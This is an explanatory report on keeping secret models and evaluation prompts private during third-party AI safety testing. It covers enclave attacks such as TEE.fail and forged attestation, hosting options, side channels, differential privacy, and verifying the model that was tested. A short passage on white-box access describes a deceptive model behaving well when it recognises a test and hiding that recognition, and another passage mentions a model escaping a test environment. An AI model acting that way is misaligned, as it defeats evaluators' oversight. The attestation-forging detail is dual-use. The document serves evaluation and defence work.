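AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so that customers can reject reports from versions with known flaws. But the root secret yields the keys for every version, so someone who has it can claim to be running the newest firmware, and a customer who requires up-to-date firmware would not notice. Shen and Qin reported the two flaws to AMD in January and April 2026. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and the Google pilot used Intel processors.

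The pilot relied on Google to verify the attestation report, so Google could have approved a false one without Intel's help.

Trask and colleagues also write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even if it physically inspected the memory. This claim is reasonable for memory modules removed from a server but wrong for a running server, as researchers had shown ten months before Google announced the pilot. The paper does not mention their work.

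### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack on enclaves. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and observes the encrypted traffic. They built their set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had often dismissed such attacks as too expensive to worry about.

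The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A cloud operator has both, and so does anyone who buys a suitable server. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker does not have to reconnect the device afterward.

The underlying weakness is that server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions without the key. Intel's early enclaves for personal computers used a stronger method, but they protected at most 256 megabytes, according to Goodin. Server enclaves often have to protect terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them down badly.

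The researchers took Intel machines that passed every check as fully up to date and extracted the keys that underpin attestation. They could then sign a report for any computer, listing any software they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes a test in which a forged report contained nonsensical hashes and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

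NVIDIA's attestation failed as well. The GPU's report did not identify the virtual machine using the card, so the researchers could present a report from a card in another computer as their own. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, with no enclave protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's newest processors, though they do not report obtaining the chip's own attestation key.

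Suppose A, in the invented example, buys one Intel server and extracts its key. A then tells the others that an ordinary computer is the enclave for adding up their incident counts. C asks for an attestation and receives a report with a valid signature, the random number C has just supplied and the expected hash, 7e41. C sends its count of 5, and A reads it. C made every check it was supposed to make and Intel did nothing dishonest, but A could use the key from one server to sign a false report for a different computer.

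The researchers tested their attack on copies of real services, including Secret Network, a blockchain platform that kept customers' data in Intel enclaves on machines belonging to many operators. All the enclaves shared a master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network's data. After an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, Secret Network had stopped accepting new machines and limited itself to a list of trusted ones.

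That earlier attack, WireTap, and a similar one called Battering RAM became public about a month before TEE.fail. They worked only on servers with an older type of memory. AMD had already added a start-up check against a related attack, BadRAM, but Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM gets past such checks because it interferes only after the machine has started.

### What the chip makers say

Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

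Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption in current chips. They expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. New chips could encrypt memory differently, but Intel told Goodin that full protection would bring significant cost trade-offs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

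Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a product meant for guarded data centres, but customers may not know about the exclusion. Goodin quotes Anthropic as writing that an enclave for private AI chats "includes protections against physical attacks", and NVIDIA as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". NVIDIA's more technical documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but a developer's lawyers might well read only the marketing page and miss this.

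### Checking where the machine is

An attestation report identifies the processor and the software it loaded, but not the building where the processor is located. *Mind the Gap: Where TEE Attestations Fall Short and Why We Need Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that participants should receive cryptographic proof that the machine belongs to a known data-centre operator, which it calls "proof of cloud".

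In Sakurai's version, the organisation that runs a data centre records the unique identifier of each machine's processor and signs a certificate for each machine. A participant that receives an attestation report compares the identifier in the chip maker's evidence with the one in the certificate. A key that A has stolen from its own server is tied to that server's identifier, which is not on the data centre's list, so C would reject A's report. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this extra check took about five milliseconds.

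Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. Another, from the research company Flashbots, also checks the host's hypervisor, but it needs an extra security chip and is harder to install. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which participants approve only individual processors they know to be in a secure place.

These schemes would stop an outsider with a server in a basement, but they offer little protection against the organisation that issues the certificates. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach that organisation's machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how a dishonest operator could take a certified machine out of the data centre, where it would still pass the check until the certificate expired or someone updated the records. The operator could also attack the machine without moving it.

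### Four possible hosts

The protection an enclave gives therefore depends on who can open the server. The table shows how the known attacks apply to four possible hosts. In each case, the host runs a test of a developer's secret model with an evaluator's secret prompts, and both sides are assumed to verify the machine's location. The comparison is an inference from the attacks, since nobody has tried all four arrangements.

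| Host | Who could cheat whom | What would discourage cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud | The developer could read the evaluator's prompts or fake the test | The developer's internal controls and its reputation |
| The evaluator's site | The evaluator could copy the developer's weights | Contracts and the evaluator's own security |
| A neutral cloud | The cloud company could read both sides' secrets, or help one side against the other | Guards, contracts and the company's interest in keeping customers |
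| A jointly guarded facility | Neither side could easily cheat alone, though both remain exposed to a flaw in the chip or software | Each side's guards watch the other side |

Developers are unlikely to accept the evaluator's site, because a developer cannot recover weights that someone has copied, whereas an evaluator can write new prompts after a leak, at some expense. Small evaluators also can't usually afford the physical security that a large cloud company has. The developer's own cloud is much easier to arrange, which is probably one reason the pilot used it, but the evaluator then depends on the company it is supposed to check.

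A neutral cloud provider seems the best choice for most tests if the participants can find one. A cloud company with no stake in the test may still compete with the developer. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a government could legally compel a cloud company to attack its own enclaves. If it could, an evaluator from another country might have reason to object even to a provider with no commercial interest in the test.

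A jointly guarded facility would need two locks, cameras that both sides can watch, and seals on the server. The guarding would have to start when the hardware arrives, because someone could otherwise fit a device before it began. This is expensive for one test, but several developers and evaluators could share the cost of a permanent site. Such a facility would make most sense for models whose theft would be a matter of national security.

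If A ran an enclave for the four developers, A might be able to read the counts of B, C and D. The developers can avoid having to choose a host by using additive secret sharing instead.

### What this means for the Google pilot

The pilot belongs in the table's first row, because Google owned both the model and the cloud. Intel's independence was of limited value to AVERI, since Google could have attacked its own server without involving Intel. The pilot's processor had Intel's TDX enclaves, and Goodin reports that when the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, it worked on every Intel processor that supported TDX.

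The claim by Isaac and colleagues that Google cannot see the prompts depends on the uninspected code. It also assumes that Google did not break into its own machine or falsify its own attestation. Nothing suggests that Google did either, and doing so would have taken a deliberate effort by people inside the company.

The weights never left Google's cloud, so the exercise added little risk of a physical attack on them. Almost all of the added risk fell on the prompts, although the exercise was meant to protect both sides.

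Still, the pilot offered good protection against accidental contamination. An enclave that keeps the prompts out of the developer's ordinary records makes it much less likely that an engineer will add them to a training set by mistake. For a benchmark such as AILuminate, such a mistake is probably a bigger danger than a break-in at Google's own data centre.

Isaac and colleagues also recommend the method for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies, but the argument is weaker for these uses. A security agency's prompts might reveal which weapons or vulnerabilities it knows about, so the agency would have to consider deliberate attempts to read those prompts, including by a rogue employee or a foreign spy at the cloud company. The agency would be sensible to ask for a different host.

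Without moving the model, Google could fix one of these problems by giving evaluators the original reports from Intel and NVIDIA to check with their own software. Evaluators would then no longer depend on Google's word that the reports were genuine. This would not stop a physical attack, but a dishonest host would have to carry one out to deceive the evaluators.

### Neighbours on the same server

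Even an honest host may rent other parts of the same server to strangers. Programs that share hardware can slow each other down, so one can sometimes learn what another is doing by timing its own work. Security researchers call this a side channel. Asad and colleagues list side channels among the attacks that AMD's enclaves do not promise to prevent, although AMD has closed some of them.

This question also applies to GPUs, because large models run on them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed two customers on separate GPUs in one server. Each GPU had its own memory, but both also used the server's main memory. The spying customer needed no special privileges and only measured how long its own reads from main memory took.

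The researchers used the delays to estimate the length of each answer from a language model on the other card. Their estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on refusals and on other answers) of up to 95.5%. They tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

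Many safety benchmarks count refusals. A neighbour who could detect them during a test like AVERI's might estimate the model's score before anyone published it, even though the prompts stayed secret.

The attack depends on the model continually writing data to main memory, which it may do when it does not fit on its card. Song and colleagues found no measurable leak from one widely used serving package, whose transfers came in short bursts. The full attack succeeded on only about two thirds of new runs, and it detects refusals only if they are shorter than other answers. Encrypting the memory would not obviously prevent the attack, because encryption hides the data but not how busy the memory is. But confidential mode also changes how data move between processor and card, which could make the signal stronger or weaker.

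Other researchers have found leaks in other shared parts. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on breaking the isolation between GPU users, cites attacks through the links between GPUs and through the partitions of a single GPU. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach cite SNPeek, a 2025 analysis of side channels in confidential virtual machines that relies on altering the host's hypervisor. In that method the host does the spying, so keeping other customers off the machine would not help.

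The participants can guard against neighbours by renting the whole server, so that nobody else's programs run on it during the test. A whole server costs more than a single card, but an evaluation may need it for only a few hours. Song and colleagues nearly eliminated their signal another way, by assigning the two customers to different memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory.

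### Hardware built for verification

Some researchers would prefer to replace today's enclaves with hardware designed for parties that distrust each other. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach discuss chips that derive their keys from tiny physical differences left by manufacturing, so the maker would not have to install a secret in each one. They also want outsiders to be able to verify the hardware and software. They contrast this with Apple's approach, in which one company controls the hardware from manufacture to operation and outsiders cannot independently verify it.

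Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is designed for AI chips. A separate processor, whose design outsiders could audit, would monitor the AI chip and enforce rules the parties had agreed on. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The parties could update the rules later, so the same hardware might be used to evaluate a model one month and to check a limit on training the next.

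The enclosure matters most against attacks like TEE.fail. An attacker would have to get through it to reach the wiring, and the attempt should erase the keys or leave visible damage. The enclosure would need to cover the main processor and its memory as well as the AI chip, because TEE.fail obtained its keys from the main processor's side.

This hardware is still a proposal, so nobody planning an evaluation for 2027 should count on it. A new data-centre chip normally takes years to design and manufacture, and rival companies or governments would then need time to inspect it. An enclosure around existing servers could probably be ready sooner. Before rivals relied on one, independent specialists would have to try and fail to open it without being noticed.

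## What can the results themselves give away?

Even if the hardware has no flaws, nobody opens the server and every participant follows the protocol, each developer can subtract its own count from the total of 10 to get the combined count of the other three. A, B and D together can work out C's 5. Neither secret sharing nor an enclave can prevent this, because the developers need only their own counts and the correct total, which all four agreed to ask for.

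Even without collusion, if A, B and D each published their counts, anyone who had the total could work out C's. Four real developers disclosed their cases one after another in the summer of 2026. When C agrees to the calculation, it cannot know what the others will later publish.

Two results can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose A, B and C run the count and get 8. D then joins, and the four count the same period again and get 10. Anyone who has seen both totals knows that D had 2 incidents. This is called differencing, and a minimum group size of three would not stop it, because both totals have at least three contributors.

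Software could compare each new question with earlier ones and refuse any that would reveal too much, but people can also learn from a refusal. For example, the software might withhold a total of 0 because it would show that none of the four had any incidents. Anyone who knew that rule would then take a missing total to mean 0.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn from a result about any one contribution, whatever else the reader knows or later finds out. It adds enough random noise that the same result would have been almost as likely if that contribution had been different.

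Let $M$ be the program that produces the result, and let $x$ and $x'$ be any two sets of data that differ in one contribution. The program is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, no result can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with one set of data as with the other. Suppose D knows everything about C's log except whether one incident happened, and thinks both possibilities are equally likely. A single result with $\varepsilon = 1$ could raise D's confidence in either possibility to at most 73%.

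For a total, the program can draw its noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The probability density of a noise value $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b},$$

where the scale $b$ is also the average size of the noise. The program sets $b$ to $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that one contribution can change the true total. If the true total were $t'$ instead of $t$, the density at any released number would change by a factor of at most $e^{|t-t'|/b}$. Since $t$ and $t'$ differ by at most $\Delta$, that factor is never more than $e^{\varepsilon}$.

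### Hiding an incident and hiding a developer

The four developers must decide what counts as one contribution. If they want to hide any single incident, the sensitivity is 1, because adding or removing an incident changes the total by 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a scale of 1. To hide a developer's whole count, they must first cap it, say at 10. Changing one developer's count could then change the total by up to 10, so the noise needs a scale of 10.

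| What the noise hides | Sensitivity | Noise scale at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Where a true total of 10 comes out in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 1 | 7 to 13 |
| One developer's count, capped at 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 to 40 |

With a scale of 1, the developers could still tell from the total that they had about ten incidents between them, and not one or fifty. But C wants to hide that it had 5, and this noise hides only whether it had 4, 5 or 6. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) includes group privacy among the definition's properties, which means the protection weakens as the group of records to be hidden grows. For five incidents, the factor of 2.72 becomes $e^5$, or about 148. A, B and D could subtract their combined 5 from the noisy total and get a good estimate of C's count.

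With a scale of 10, the noise is on average as large as the total itself. The range in the table includes every total that four capped counts could produce, from 0 to 40, and about 18% of results would be negative. The program could replace negative results with 0 without weakening privacy, because further processing of a released number can't reveal more about the data behind it. The developers would still learn almost nothing from the result.

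They could reduce the noise by lowering the cap. With a cap of 3, the scale would be 3, but C's 5 incidents would count as 3, making the total 8 before they added any noise. They could instead choose $\varepsilon = 5$, which would reduce the scale for a cap of 10 to 2. The formula would then allow a factor of 148 for a whole developer, which is hardly any protection.

More contributors would solve the problem, because the noise depends on how much one contributor can change the total, not on how many there are. Four hundred developers with the same average would have 1,000 incidents, and noise with a scale of 10 would typically change that by about 1%. This is why differential privacy suited LinkedIn's 70 million rows. According to NIST, the technology is relatively mature, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it successfully, but a lack of standards makes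 vendors' promises hard to assess. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help with this. Developers should ask a vendor whether its promise covers an incident or a whole company, since covering a company takes ten times as much noise in this example.

They also have to decide who generates the noise. If A did, A could subtract it and recover the exact total. An enclave or a multiparty protocol can draw the noise without showing it to anyone. If each developer added part of the noise, any three could together subtract their own parts, so each part would have to be large enough to protect its developer without the others.

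### The cost of asking again

Repeating a question gradually removes the protection. If the program answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise of scale 10, the average answer would typically be within about 1 of the true total. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons. Two results at $\varepsilon = 1$ together give the guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$, so participants can set a total budget and stop once they reach it.

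Suppose the developers want a running total every month for a year, with a budget of 1 for the whole year. An incident in January affects all twelve totals, so each total can use only a twelfth of the budget. The noise then needs a scale of 12 to hide even a single incident. Separate monthly totals would avoid this, because each incident would affect only one of them. They would not help to hide a developer, because a developer contributes every month.

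Dwork and Roth (2014) note in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that most work in the field considers a single, unchanging database that people analyse many times. Incident logs keep growing, and a developer may also correct old entries. The four would therefore need to specify what happens to the privacy budget when their data change.

### Questions that reveal less

Enough noise to hide one of four contributors would make the total useless. The developers would do better to ask a question whose exact answer reveals less.

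One option is to reveal only whether the total is at least 8. In this case it is, so A, B and D, which had 5 incidents between them, learn that C had at least 3, but not that it had exactly 5. A threshold can still sometimes reveal a party's exact count. If the other three had 7 incidents and the total were below 8, they would know that C had none.

Another question is often better than asking for the total. To judge whether the contractor was at fault, C could ask whether at least three of the four developers had any incidents. The answer is yes, which suggests the problem was not only C's. Even if A, B and D pooled everything they knew, they would learn only that C had at least one incident.

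Asking enough threshold questions reveals the exact total. With counts capped at 10, there are 41 possible totals, and six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. A program that shuts down after one answer, like the one Trask and colleagues describe for the two millionaires, prevents this. The developers could also write the permitted questions into the program before anyone enters a count. The limit on questions should apply to the whole group, because four participants with two questions each could pool eight answers.

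Fewer rounds also give fewer opportunities for differencing. If the developers count once every six months and new members join only at the start of a period, no two totals cover the same incidents with different participants. But the developers may notice a faulty test environment months later than they would with monthly counts.

A threshold test with added noise is reliable only when the true total is far from the threshold. With enough noise to hide one developer's entire contribution, the program would correctly report that a total of 10 meets a threshold of 8 in only 59% of runs. For a total of 30, it would be correct in about 94%. A noisy threshold could therefore warn of a very large number of incidents, but it could not reliably classify totals close to the threshold.

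The four developers can also check a question in advance by listing every possible answer and working out what each group of participants could deduce from it. The calculation is short with only four developers, and C could refuse a question if any possible answer would reveal too much. Unlike differential privacy, this check can't account for facts that somebody publishes later.

### How much fits in a test report

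Tests of a secret model raise the same problem, because the result may contain information about the weights, the prompts or both. The simplest safeguard is to limit the size of the report that leaves the enclave.

Smuggling out a trillion-parameter model's 1 terabyte of weights would take at least a million 1-megabyte reports, or a thousand years at a thousand reports a year. A small set of added weights that adapts a model to a new task would be easier to smuggle out, because it might take up only tens of megabytes and fit in a few dozen reports.

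Prompts are much smaller than weights. At 200 characters each, 5,000 prompts fit in 1 megabyte without compression, so one report could contain an entire benchmark. Hidden code in the model's software might copy the prompts into the report, which would reveal them to the developer if it receives the report. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI received the answers and Google did not, so Google could not have obtained the prompts this way.

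An architecture takes up even less space. An engineer could fit a description of the number of layers, their width and how they connect on a single page. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) warn in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs the model can be highly sensitive. Each of those sizes is a single number. A limit on the size of the results therefore protects the weights but little else.

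Restricting the form of the report works better. A refusal rate rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information, and ten such rates carry less than 9 bytes. A score printed to fifteen decimal places has room for about six characters of hidden text in digits that nobody would normally read. A thousand of these scores could hide 30 prompts or a description of the architecture.

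The stricter format also makes the report less useful. A developer that learns only that its model failed 12% of the prompts does not know what to fix. The evaluator could release a few of the failed prompts and remove them from the benchmark. The developer would then see some real failures, and the remaining prompts would stay secret.

### From probabilities to a model's internal workings

Even an ordinary answer can reveal details of a model's architecture if it is detailed enough. In 2024, researchers showed that the probabilities some commercial models assigned to possible next words revealed the width of their internal layers. A model calculates scores for perhaps 100,000 possible words from only a few thousand internal numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently. An outsider can work out how many internal numbers there are by comparing many sets of scores. Companies have since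 restricted the details their APIs return.

Researchers now want evaluators to see much more than probabilities. Black-box tests show evaluators only a model's answers, while white-box access also covers its internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that a deceptive model could behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so evaluators could look for signs of this in its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They could also steer the model by changing those numbers, as in the tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

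Activations can reveal details of the model that produced them, including its weights. An evaluator who receives one layer's activations can count them to find the layer's width. If a tool returned the numbers entering and leaving a table of weights, the evaluator could eventually work out the weights by solving simultaneous equations, even if the tool never returned them directly.

Raw activations are also bulky. If a model keeps 8,000 numbers for each token in each of 100 layers, at two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up 1.6 megabytes, more than the whole report in the earlier example. Under a strict size limit, the evaluator would therefore have to analyse activations inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions.

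### The glass-box proposal

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that accountability, safety and public trust require more than black-box tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, the highest of which combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests this level may suit models whose capabilities have suddenly jumped, tests that a release decision depends on, and cases where privacy tools can support the access.

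*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a "glass-box" arrangement in which evaluators could study a model's internals without taking the model away. The arrangement is meant to find problems that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as suppressed capabilities or hazardous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed.

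The model would run in an enclave. Evaluators would study it through a standard set of instruments, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which would return analytical signals but not the raw parameters. Results would leave through a controlled exit designed to limit how much anyone could extract. The paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

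The paper calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready". That is fair for speed and availability, but since the physical attacks of 2025, whether the label holds also depends on who hosts the machine. The paper describes the instruments as a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested, and recommends starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. The governed exit will probably be the hardest part to get right, because it has to let through a finding about deception but block a few numbers that describe the architecture, and both may be equally short.

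The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tested part of a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave for the trial, describe a plan for instruments that would capture activations, steer the model, trace which of its specialised parts handle each token and measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Exit controls would restrict and monitor what evaluators could take out. In the trial, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters and publicly available weights, on eight H200 GPUs, using vLLM-Lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

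Confidential mode made this work take about a third longer, mostly because the tool cannot use recorded instruction sequences. The instruments added only a few percentage points.

The tool covers only some of the planned instruments. According to *vLLM-Lens*, it works only with the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Its developers have used it on models with up to a trillion parameters. The largest model needed four machines, though, and running a model across several machines is still difficult in confidential mode.

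*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a broader gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put into use. Pour Demain's trial narrows that gap for the instruments, and McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it also demonstrated the access controls. But they report only speed measurements, which don't show how much a determined evaluator could have smuggled out in the results.

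## How can participants know that the data and the model are the real ones?

The techniques that hide C's count from its rivals would also hide a false count. If A enters 0 instead of 3, the program adds 0, 0, 5 and 2, and everyone sees 7. A can add the missing 3 to get the true total of 10, while B, C and D believe the wrong figure. Even a protocol with malicious security would not detect this, because A has followed every step correctly.

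If the four had read out their numbers to each other, C might have asked how A had no incidents in the same contractor's tests. When the inputs are secret, nobody can question A's 0 because nobody else sees it. Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, write that private joint analysis cannot verify whether participants are truthful about their own data, so they look for analyses in which telling the truth is each participant's best choice.

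### Questions that reward an honest answer

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, each participant sends one input to a trusted centre, which announces the result to everybody. Each participant wants above all to know the right answer, and would also like the others to get it wrong. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would rather be the only one who has it.

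Their theorems cover functions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. Let $w(x, y)$ be the answer when one participant enters $x$ (0 for no, 1 for yes) and the others enter $y$. Honest reporting fails in two cases:

- The function is reversible, meaning that for some participant $w(0, y) \neq w(1, y)$ whatever $y$ is. That participant can lie, see the wrong answer and flip it.
- The function is dominated, meaning that one of a participant's inputs settles the answer by itself, although the participant's other input could have led to a different answer. Someone with the decisive input already knows the answer and can lie without losing anything.

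If neither is true, a participant who lies will sometimes see a right answer and sometimes a wrong one, and can't tell which. A participant who expects the others to be honest therefore does best by being honest.

The theorems don't cover a sum of counts, but a sum fails for the same reason as a reversible function, because A can always undo the effect of its own lie. Asking whether anyone had an incident doesn't help either. A had 3, so it already knows the answer is yes and will still know it after entering "no".

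The question from the previous section, whether at least three of the four had any incidents, does pass. If A falsely enters "no", only C and D are counted as having had incidents, and the announced answer is "no". A can't tell whether two of the others had incidents, which would make the true answer "yes", or fewer did. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that asking for the second-highest number in a group would also pass, but asking for the highest would not. C, whose true count is 5, could enter 0, see 3 announced as the highest, and know that the true highest is 5.

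All this assumes that A wants the right answer above all. A real developer may care more about hiding its count of 3 from lawyers and regulators. McGrew, Porter and Shoham's *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation* adds the wishes to hide one's own input and to discover other people's. If participants put their own privacy first, a function also fails when an answer can reveal somebody's input with certainty. The three-of-four question then fails, because if the answer is "yes", B, which had no incidents, learns that A, C and D all had some. If participants care more about keeping others ignorant than about getting the right answer, no function works.

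Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that small payments can make honesty the best choice for any yes-or-no function when the participants' inputs are related, as they probably would be if one contractor's mistake had affected them all. The centre bases each payment on how well a participant's report fits what the others reported. In practice, though, a small payment would hardly persuade a company to be honest if it expects an honest count to appear in a lawsuit.

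The same motives can lead a participant to withhold the last message of a protocol. In the secret-sharing example, D could wait for the other three column sums and then withhold its own, so that only D would know the total. Halpern and Teague show that participants who want the answer, and prefer that few others get it, cannot compute a function by any procedure with a fixed running time. Randomised procedures can work because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. An enclave that sends the result to all four participants at once largely avoids the problem.

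### Unaltered, complete and true

Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a log since a certain date. A hashes its log together with a long random number and publishes the hash, which commits A to that log. The random number stops C from testing guesses about the log against the hash. When the calculation runs, the program checks that A's log and random number produce the published hash. A therefore cannot change its count after hearing the others' results or receiving a press inquiry without failing the check.

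A could still commit to a false log, but signatures make this harder. If the contractor signs a numbered record of each test run when the run finishes, A can't edit a record without breaking its signature or drop one without leaving a gap in the numbers. The developers must then trust the contractor to have recorded each run correctly, including the runs affected by its own mistake.

Hashes and signatures can't show that an event is missing from a log if the developer or contractor never recorded it. Someone has to compare the log with an outside source, such as billing records or network traffic. The four would need to agree on a right of inspection before they start. An inspector could then visit a year later, ask A to open its commitment, and check a random sample.

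Small omissions are hard to find this way. Suppose A ran 1,000 tests and left the 3 that had incidents out of its log (these figures are also invented). An inspector who checks 100 tests at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one omission, and would have to check about 630 for a 95% chance. A 27% chance might still deter A if the penalty were large and the other developers would hear about it.

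A log can also be unaltered and complete but wrong. A may have classed an escape from a test environment as a technical fault in good faith, or may not have discovered it yet, as with several of the real incidents of 2026. To find such errors, a person has to look at what the model did, and A may have good reasons to keep that material private.

### The tested model and the model in use

A test result is useful to the public only if the developer tested the model that the public gets. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a provider could serve something else under the same name: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from another family, or a version with further training. This isn't necessarily fraud, since a company may compress a model to save money without thinking of the safety tests.

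Outsiders can sometimes tell from the answers alone that a provider has swapped in a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical check for providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which can't be detected from any single response. One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. The check has to allow for slight differences in text that arise because honest providers run the same model in different ways. The experiments used models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and scored the answers on a local machine. An evaluator without a copy of a secret model could not score its answers this way.

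For a secret model, the developer can commit to a hash of the weights. An enclave computes the hash during the test and includes it in the signed result. The public service also has to run in an enclave and report the same hash, because a hash published on a website doesn't prove which model is answering users. The hash must also cover everything else that changes the model's behaviour, since a developer could leave the main weights untouched but load a small set of extra weights alongside them, or change the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

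### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this at the University of Cambridge. Their design has three steps:

1. If the full model is too large for the enclave, the developer sends it in encrypted form to one enclave that compresses it. That enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
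2. The developer and the evaluator each send encrypted material to a fresh enclave, which runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases a single aggregate result. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record meant to make later changes visible.
3. A user connects to an enclave that has fetched these statements. It loads the developer's model and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

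The team ran Llama-3.1-8B on AWS's Nitro enclaves, which at the time had no GPUs, and compressed each parameter to 4 bits to save memory. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarising news) and ToxicChat (provoking toxic replies).

| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
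| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues say in their introduction that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their prices give about 48 times. The 21.7 figure compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside any enclave. Most of the cost therefore came from not using a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubled it. They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements on Hopper and Blackwell cards found far lower overhead than that, so cost is no longer a strong objection to the design.

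The compression step is more doubtful. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and treat the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. The accuracy figures they report for the two models differ by 7.5 percentage points, though they attribute the gap to context size as well as precision. A signed link between the models' hashes proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. With a GPU enclave, the developer could often skip compression and test the full model.

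Users must also trust the maker of the enclave, in this case AWS, which also runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which signature to trust. Repeated audits make a false result less likely, but they also increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and prompts. They also assumed that memory encryption would keep out physical attackers, but a few months later the TEE.fail attack defeated it on Intel and AMD servers.

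### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it would show that a model with a committed set of weights gives certain answers to certain prompts. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker or the owner of a building.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers, modulo a prime, and commits to the numbers in them. Most of a language model's calculation consists of long sums, which can be checked with the sumcheck protocol. In each round, the checker sends the developer a random number, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a developer who claimed a false total would almost certainly fail one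 of them. For functions such as softmax, the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs.

The proof has to account for every intermediate number, so it is slow to produce. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that the system zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine generated in 0.095 seconds.

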